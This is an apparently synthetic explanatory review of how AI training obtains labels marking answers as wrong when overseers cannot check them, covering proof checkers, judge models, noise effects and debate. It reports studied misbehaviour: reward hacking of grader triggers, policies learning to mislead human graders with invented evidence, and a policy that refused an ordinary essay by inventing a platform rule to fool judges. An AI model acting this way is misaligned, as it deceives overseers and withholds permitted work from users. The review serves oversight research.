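# Where reliable "this is wrong" labels come from when overseers cannot check the answer

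## What a "this is wrong" label is and what makes it reliable

A "this is wrong" label, or flag, is a judgment that an AI system's answer is incorrect. Developers need many of these labels to train language models further after the models have learned to predict text. In this further training, the model, called the policy, writes an answer, an overseer (a person, a team or another model) grades it, and an algorithm makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely.

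With human feedback, annotators compare answers and pick the better one. With AI feedback, a capable language model does this instead. With verifiable rewards, a program scores the answer, for instance by running code against test cases. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey all three and note that verifiable rewards work only where somebody can check outputs objectively. Much of what people want from AI cannot be checked that way.

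### Four ways the truth can be missing

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, whether or not anyone knows it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) similarly defines it as the true value of what a label is meant to measure, and warns that this value may be unknown or contested for a given item. Researchers often respond by having experts label a subset of items and treating these "gold labels" as the truth. Gold labels are still opinions, and how well they substitute for the truth depends on why it is missing.

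Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that measuring how well GPT-4 forecasts would require waiting until each question resolves. Some outcomes never happen because the decision prevents them. For example, if a court jails a suspect, nobody can find out whether the suspect would have reoffended on release.

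Sometimes an answer can be checked, but checking is too expensive. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) puts automatic grading at fractions of a cent and milliseconds per answer, which is cheap and fast enough for millions of training attempts. Human graders are slower and more expensive. A specialist could look up every citation in one legal memo written by a model, but could not do this for a million memos.

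Other answers are beyond human ability to check. Anyone can see who won a chess game, but people cannot tell whether a particular move by a superhuman engine was a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty in AI safety research. It describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what honesty tests imply about a model that nobody can safely try out in a dangerous situation. Adding more reviewers helps little, because reviewers with the same blind spot will approve the same bad argument. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

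Some questions have no settled right answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) collects agreement figures for subjective labelling tasks, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. Annotators reached 27% on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, and 46% on HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. Low agreement does not prove that a question has no right answer, since tired or careless annotators disagree too. The usual remedy is to take a vote, but *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects that the winning label then depends on who happened to be in the pool of annotators.

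There is a formal way to separate this last case from the others. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, takes a task with input X and target output Y and defines a reliability ceiling, R\* = I(X;Y)/H(Y). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the input resolves. The shortfall splits in two:

1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

The term δ_r covers information that exists but is absent from the input, such as a further medical test. The term δ_u covers information with no determinate value, such as a reader's taste. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both are zero, as for formal proofs, ideally verifiable if only δ_r is positive, and unverifiable if δ_u is positive. These categories depend on what the input determines and not on what an overseer can check, so a formal proof counts as fully verifiable even if no living person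 could follow it.

How someone building a source of labels can get around this depends on why the overseer cannot check the answer. If the outcome comes late, they can wait for it. If the check is expensive, they can pay for it. If checking the answer is beyond human ability, they need help from other models or some indirect test. If there is no settled fact, the overseer has to choose a rule first, and a "this is wrong" label can then be right or wrong only about whether the answer complies with that rule.

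### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics shows how labelling works when the truth can be checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is software that performs this check, using a small core program called the kernel to verify every step. Hales's list of theorems with formal proofs includes the four-color theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the recent result that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force. *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also passed computer checks in November 2026, and that the communities around Lean and its library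 Mathlib declared full confidence in it.

A wrong answer can get past even a formal proof checker. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks proofs and not statements, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes a case where nobody had done this. An AI prover, AlphaProof, quickly produced a valid proof of the wrong inequality for a number theory project. The formal statement used whole-number division by mistake, so Lean treated n^(3/2) as n^1.

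The kernel itself can also fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report that isolated the fault. *Xena's …and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that code written by an AI needs some further tests first. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

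One more caution applies to flags in particular. When Lean rejects a proof, the proof has failed, but the theorem may still be true.

### Why refuting can be easier than confirming

Outside mathematics, an overseer who cannot confirm an answer may still be able to refute it. Suppose a model writes a sorting program and claims that it works on every list. The overseer cannot prove this claim with a thousand successful runs but can disprove it with one wrongly sorted list. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, traces this asymmetry to Karl Popper's philosophy of science and argues that, for training, annotators should more often say what is wrong with an answer than which of two answers is better.

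The overseer does not need to know the right answer either. Fluri and colleagues imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. If the same model gives Argentina less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, regardless of the results. The contradiction does not show which one, so the label applies to the pair rather than to a single forecast.

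Whether a claim is easier to refute or to confirm depends on its form. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. Finding such a setting can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick. A single working setting refutes the policy's answer if that answer was "no setting works", and confirms it if the answer was "some setting works". To refute the second answer, the overseer has to rule out every possible setting.

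Cheng makes the stronger claim that errors form a discrete and finite set, which developers could in principle list in full. The examples do not support a claim this strong. Checkers can easily verify that "Paris is not the capital of Germany" because they already know it, but nobody has a counterexample ready for a subtly mistaken safety assessment. Cheng concedes that errors in helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to list this way.

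A flag backed by a valid counterexample is conclusive, but a pass usually means only that nobody found a problem, so its strength as evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

### How a flag reaches the model

In reinforcement learning a flag becomes a low reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's account of training its reasoning model, gives a common recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes that attempt up or down:

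advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an overseer flags three of eight attempts at a question, and each flagged attempt gets a reward of 0 while the others get 1. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passed attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each flagged attempt −1.29. The advantages sum to zero over the group, so each flagged attempt is weighted more heavily than each passed one because there are fewer of them. If the overseer had flagged all eight attempts, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

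The other route is to pair the flagged answer, as the rejected one, with a preferred answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used method for training on such preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The group of eight yields up to 5 × 3 = 15 pairs.

A few labelling errors can spoil many pairs in this format. Suppose one of the five passed attempts is wrong and one of the three flagged attempts is right. With these two errors in eight labels, only 4 × 2 = 8 of the 15 pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one. Of the other seven, four rank one right answer above another, two rank one wrong answer above another, and one ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

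A model can learn a lot from "this is wrong" labels alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight attempts per problem. When they penalized the wrong attempts and ignored the right ones, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of problems in the MATH test set at the first try, compared with 93.9% when they used GRPO with both kinds of attempt. Rewarding only the right attempts made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers too alike, so with more than eight tries per problem it did worse than the untrained model.

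They explain that a penalty lowers the probability of the wrong step and spreads the freed probability over the alternatives, in proportion to how likely the model already found them. The method therefore needs a model that already tends to produce some right answers. The flags also came from an automatic checker, and the result alone does not show that the method would work with flags that are wrong one time in four. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that right and wrong samples are both essential.

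Some "this is wrong" labels are more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and builds its own training method on wrong answers with plausible reasoning. This is a problem for overseers, because plausible wrong answers are the ones they are most likely to miss.

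### Counting the errors in a batch

Four terms describe how good a labeller is. A false pass is a wrong answer that the labeller calls right, and a false alarm is a right answer that it calls wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the labeller flags as wrong, and flag precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The labeller flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

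| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 240 | 60 (false passes) | 300 |
| Right answers | 70 (false alarms) | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Of the 310 flagged answers, 240 are wrong, so the flag's precision is 77%. The other 70 flags, nearly a quarter, mark right answers as wrong. Of the 690 answers that pass, 60 are wrong, or about 9%.

These figures depend on both the labeller and the batch. If the policy improves until only 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same labeller flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, and its precision drops to 30%. A labeller that works well early in training can therefore produce mostly wrong flags later. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the labeller still gets about 90% of its verdicts right, although one that passed every answer would get 95%.

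Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false passes, which they and many other papers call false positives, do more damage than false alarms. In their account, a false pass teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds reward from a good answer. False alarms do more harm than that in GRPO, where a right answer wrongly flagged in the group of eight gets −1.29, which pushes the policy away from it. A better reason to worry about false passes is that training can reinforce them. If the 60 wrong answers that passed have something in common, such as a confident reference to a source that does not exist, the policy gets reward for that feature and produces more of it. This is reward hacking, gaining reward by exploiting errors in the grading. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI-written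 research, where optimizing for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A catch rate of 80% measured before training may therefore fall during training.

There is also a theoretical reason to take a small error rate seriously. Lechner and colleagues study a learner that sees only a judge's verdicts on debates, never the true labels. They prove that for any constant d above 1 there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a faithful judge, but where k corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, k bad labels cause roughly k mistakes plus a slower-growing term. This worst-case result shows what can happen, but we can infer little from it about a typical training run.

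In practice, the 80% and the 10% come from a sample of answers for which the overseer knows the truth. Adding a second labeller helps only to the extent that it misses different answers from the first.

### Labels with a probability attached

A labeller can also report the probability that the answer is wrong, which gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Grading these reports requires a proper scoring rule, under which a labeller gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

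The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability that an answer is wrong and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a labeller reports an 80% probability of error and the answer is wrong, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, here −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Lower is better for both. The two scores differ most in how they treat overconfidence. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite if a labeller reports a zero probability of error and the answer is wrong.

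Some rules that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, a labeller who believed 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.16 for the honest report and 0.20 for the exaggerated one.

For the batch of 1,000, a labeller that knew only the overall error rate and gave every answer a 30% chance of being wrong would have an average Brier score of 0.21. One that gave each of the 310 flagged answers a 77% chance and each of the others a 9% chance would score about 0.11. Calculating either score requires the true verdicts, which are easy to get once a forecast has resolved but impossible to get for an answer whose outcome never becomes known.

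## Asking a judge directly whether an answer is wrong

The simplest way to get a "this is wrong" label is to have a judge, either a person or a language model, read the question and the answer and give a verdict. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses a typical version, in which a language model is prompted to act as a strict grader and to solve the problem independently, without an answer key. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a pass.

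Asking a judge directly is the baseline for the other methods because the judge only has to read each answer once. Critics, debates and cross-examination all add work, so they are worth using only if they produce better labels than the judge would alone. Google DeepMind, for example, compared its debate training with a judge-only baseline.

Language models asked to judge answers tend to pass too many wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. In one study, on MATH-500 mathematics problems, a language-model judge had 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false alarms, while a rule-based checker that compared final answers with a key had no false passes and 10.4% false alarms. In another, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A judge's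 results on a weak model's answers are therefore a poor guide to how many errors it will catch in a strong model's.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

Two judges with the same false-pass rate can have very different effects on training, depending on which wrong answers they pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format.

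Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO, the training recipe that compares several attempts at the same question. The outcome depends on one number:

J = catch rate − false-alarm rate

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the judge flags. The labeller in the earlier batch of 1,000 answers caught 80% of the wrong ones and flagged 10% of the right ones, so its J is 0.7. The average advantage of right answers is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This difference is about 1.51 for that batch, and would be 2.18 with perfect labels. Each update still pushes the policy in the right direction, but about 69% as strongly as with perfect labels.

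In their simplified model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes over time as follows, with η as the learning rate:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

Real training runs have fixed budgets, so a delay can still reduce accuracy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the whole group of rewards for a question. With 20% of groups reversed, its scores late in training were within 1 point of those from clean training, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. With 30% reversed, scores were about 2 points lower, and from 40% they dropped substantially.

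Reversing a whole group is also mild noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so when 20% of groups are reversed, the average update is still 80% − 20% = 60% of the clean one. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual attempts instead, reversing only 10% of them lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

Models also differ in how many wrong rewards they can tolerate in training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with none flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and other models may not tolerate as many wrong rewards.

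### Systematic errors get amplified

A policy cannot learn to trigger a random error, but it can learn to trigger a systematic one, and this leads to reward hacking.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums of long decimal numbers. They measured how often the trained models got such sums right on the first try.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
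|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Flags half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the policy mostly kept doing the arithmetic and put the word in front. Progress stopped because almost every attempt passed, which left no difference in reward to learn from. With "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, instead of doing the arithmetic.

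The damage depended mainly on how often the policy already produced the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be right. The checker's starting error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that passed near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that passed them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

Systematic false alarms did less harm because the policy could often avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

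Using the perfect checker at every tenth training step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

These triggers are artificial. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied errors closer to those a judge might make. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in a mathematics answer key with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, then trained that model on the key. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses from such data, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in that work were right. A judge that shared the policy's misconceptions would reward the policy's mistakes in the same way.

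### Human judges can be misled

Before most of this work, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed the problem with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. As automatic substitutes for human judgement, they used reward models trained on people's ratings to score the answers and the two simplest test cases to score the programs. They then asked people to grade answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

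People approved more of the answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose. On the passages, the false-pass rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests the graders thought to try. The graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain why they missed errors.

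The time limits make these results less surprising. Graders had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes for a program. Even before the model was trained, they picked the wrong one of two possible answers about 41–43% of the time, only a little better than chance. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The experiment does not show how graders would do with more time, but large-scale labelling usually has to be quick.

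### Model judges can be misled too

Zhou ran a similar experiment without people. The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged them itself, without an answer key. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer the answers it had passed to those it had flagged as wrong. After two rounds, Zhou graded the model's final answers to 1,319 test problems against a key that had been available to neither the policy nor the judge.

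The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The false-pass rate rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou used the true answers as the reward instead, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

The policy's accuracy was low because the prompt deliberately made it answer without reasoning at length, which left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy. The judge can overstate accuracy only by passing wrong answers, so the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason step by step, it got 76–88% of problems right and the gap was only 9–13 points. The large gap shows what can happen when a policy fails most of the time, which is when a developer most needs good labels.

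Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou combined Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B into an ensemble that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. After training, the ensemble accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers in one run, up from 44% before training, and an average of 65% across three runs.

Correlated errors are only part of the explanation. In the run with the 55% figure, the three judges separately passed 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so all three would have passed about 47% even if their errors had been independent. Training against one judge had also made the answers more convincing to the others. When Zhou used the ensemble's verdict as the reward, the ensemble's false-pass rate rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also passed wrong answers more often.

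### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. When Zhou made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, that rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still passed 97% of right answers.

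There is a simple bound behind this. The judge now passes an answer only if it matches the judge's own, so a wrong answer gets through only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's, then

false-pass rate ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it had room to reason, so the bound was about 7%. The actual rate can be much lower, because two solvers that both go wrong often reach different wrong answers.

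In three training runs that used this method as the reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so this short experiment showed that the reward was hard to exploit but not that it could improve the policy much.

The weakness of answer-first judging is that it uses the judge's own solution as an answer key. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge was a far better solver than the policy, which had to answer without reasoning. An overseer who cannot check the answer is usually a worse solver than the policy.

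Suppose the judge solves only 10% of the problems. The bound then allows a false-pass rate of up to 90%. Even if the judge never makes the same mistake as the policy, it flags 90% of the right answers, because they differ from its own wrong answers. In the batch with 700 right and 300 wrong answers, it would flag 630 right ones and all 300 wrong ones. Its flag precision would be 32%, compared with 30% for flagging answers at random.

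Zhou saw the method fail this way on programming problems. A policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge selected the one it rated highest. When the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the share of selected programs it passed was 59 percentage points higher than the share that were actually correct. Requiring it to commit to its own solution before judging widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the same change reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

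The method also needs answers that can be compared, such as sums, where correct answers match exactly. Two good essays on the same subject may have little in common, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to improve a judge is to let it think longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests, which have no answer key. They used the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies.

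Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies trained with these judges came close to the top score of 9 from their own judge, but by the end of training gpt-oss-120b was rating them lower. Larger judges only delayed this, and detailed grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better, since gpt-oss-120b's scores for them also kept rising. Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one such policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently used the same strategy. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it. It added a line marking the end of the response, praised its refusal as correct, and made up a rule against writing such essays.

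The trick worked on other judges too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 92.4%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When judges were trained without the written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the policies trained against them, as it had to policies trained against non-reasoning judges. One plausible explanation is that the smaller judges learned the larger model's mistakes along with its standards, so answers that fooled one would also fool the other.

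Tests on a fixed set of answers gave little warning of how training would turn out. The best non-reasoning judge without added criteria scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Despite these similar scores, the outcomes in training were very different, and neither was good.

In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on short pieces of text known to fool it. The retraining prevented all eight of the training collapses they had seen, but a new search still found text that produced false-pass rates of 9–31%.

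### Signs that a judge is failing

The clearest sign is that the reward from the judge rises while accuracy on a hidden set of answers falls or stays flat. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy stayed flat. In a run by Plesner and colleagues with a weak 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the policy's score on real program tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652.

The hidden check has to work differently from the judge, for example by using known answers or running tests. In the reasoning-judge study, the hidden check was another language model, and the scores it gave rose along with the reward. Audits against hidden answers can test any source of labels, not just judges.

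Zhou estimates some of the risk before training starts by multiplying the judge's false-pass rate by the share of answers that are wrong. This gives the share of all answers that are wrong but pass. It was about 51% for Qwen3-4B and would be 6% for the earlier batch of 1,000. Across Zhou's settings, those with a higher share had a larger gap after training.

The policy's outputs may also start to look alike. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. Length alone is a less useful sign. Zhou found that the wrong answers that fooled the judge got shorter with a Qwen policy, while outputs got longer with a Gemma policy.

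The judge's verdicts deserve the same attention. Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason at different lengths, and policies exploited a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that averaged 200. The study compared different judges rather than one judge over time, but its result is a reason to look closely if a judge's verdicts become shorter during training.

A judge may also repeat the policy's answer and present it as its own solution. An overseer can detect this by comparing the judge's false-pass rate with the bound for answer-first judging. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each solution, its false-pass rate was 72%, although a judge that solved 93% of the problems independently could not have exceeded 7%. The comparison requires some problems with known answers and a separate measurement of how often the judge solves them without seeing the policy's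 answer.

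## Adding a critic: single critiques and debate

A judge that would pass a faulty program may flag it once somebody points to the fault. The simplest arrangement is a single critique. One model (the proposer) answers the question, and a second model (the critic) agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives reasons. The judge reads the question, the answer and the critique, then passes or flags the answer. In a debate, the proposer and the critic also reply to each other for one or more rounds before the judge decides.

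Suppose the answer is a program for sorting lists, and the critic objects that it drops repeated numbers, for example from the list 3, 3, 1. The judge can check that list instead of searching for a failing input, and can dismiss the objection if the program returns 1, 3, 3. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI, expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie. That expectation fails for wrong arguments that nobody can refute in the time available.

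### Choices in setting up a debate

With assigned sides, each debater has to defend a particular answer, so on a question with two possible answers one debater always argues for the wrong one. With free sides, the critic may agree with the proposer. Free sides are better for labelling single answers, because a critic that has to object will also object to right answers. But when both models make the same mistake, the judge hears no objection.

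Turns can be sequential or simultaneous. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees what the other is writing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges of sequential debates favoured the second speaker. They also showed each debate in both orders. Debates commonly have three rounds and a word limit.

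In some experiments the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot, and in others everybody sees the same material.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. The consultant either defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, or defends the answer it picks as correct. The second version is called open consultancy.

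### Early results and hidden evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early success. Two models debated questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judges could not read the stories, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
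|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues used a similar set-up in 2023 and found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did.

Debate looks stronger here than it would be for most overseers because the judges could not see the story. They started near chance, and each verified quotation gave them a piece of the text. Two opponents have a reason to find the quotations that hurt each other, so debate is a good way to show the judge the relevant passages. But a model judge that could read the whole story got 92.5% right, compared with the 76% it reached through debate. Quoting more of a proof will not solve the problem for an overseer who can read all of it and still not follow it.

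In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In most of them, no evidence was hidden from the judge. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. It had a clear advantage over the weaker judge answering alone only where the judge could not see the source text, and little or no advantage on the other tasks.

They concede that assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since a judge who trusts the consultant is wrong half the time. Their results for consultants and debaters who choose their own side are more useful for producing labels. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

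### A free critic and a judge who sees everything

Elasky and colleagues ran the closest test of debate as a source of labels. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker one as judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the critic was free to agree. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, which hidden tests could grade, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which have exact solutions.

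They measured the labels with F1, which combines flag precision and catch rate:

F1 on wrong answers = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, the precision of 77% and catch rate of 80% give an F1 score of 0.79. The same calculation for the passed answers gives 0.91, and the average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.85. A judge cannot get a high macro-F1 by passing everything.

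Debate achieved a higher macro-F1 than open consultancy in three pairings: by 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, and 14.0 for the larger Qwen pair. In the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, though a real gain of 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected. The gains on the logic puzzles are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 6 to more than 20 points.

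The table shows what happened to the errors. Each cell gives false passes and then false alarms, as percentages of all answers.

| Stronger model / judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash (logic) | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 (logic) | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
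| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B (code) | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B (code) | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, false passes fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while false alarms barely changed. F1 rose by 20.8 to 24.7 points on wrong answers, but by only 4 to 7 points on right answers.

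Those falls are shares of all answers, most of which were right. The judge still passed about 22% of the wrong answers after debate in the Gemini pairing, 33% in the larger Qwen pairing and 47% in the Opus pairing. After consultancy, it passed 49%, 61% and 70%.

The choice of baseline matters too. Opus 4.5 passed fewer wrong answers when it judged alone (16.0%) than after a debate (18.5%), though debate nearly eliminated its false alarms, which fell from 21.0% to 0.8%. Consultancy had led it to pass far too many wrong answers, so debate reduced false passes only in comparison with consultancy. An overseer deciding whether to add a critic should compare it with the judge alone.

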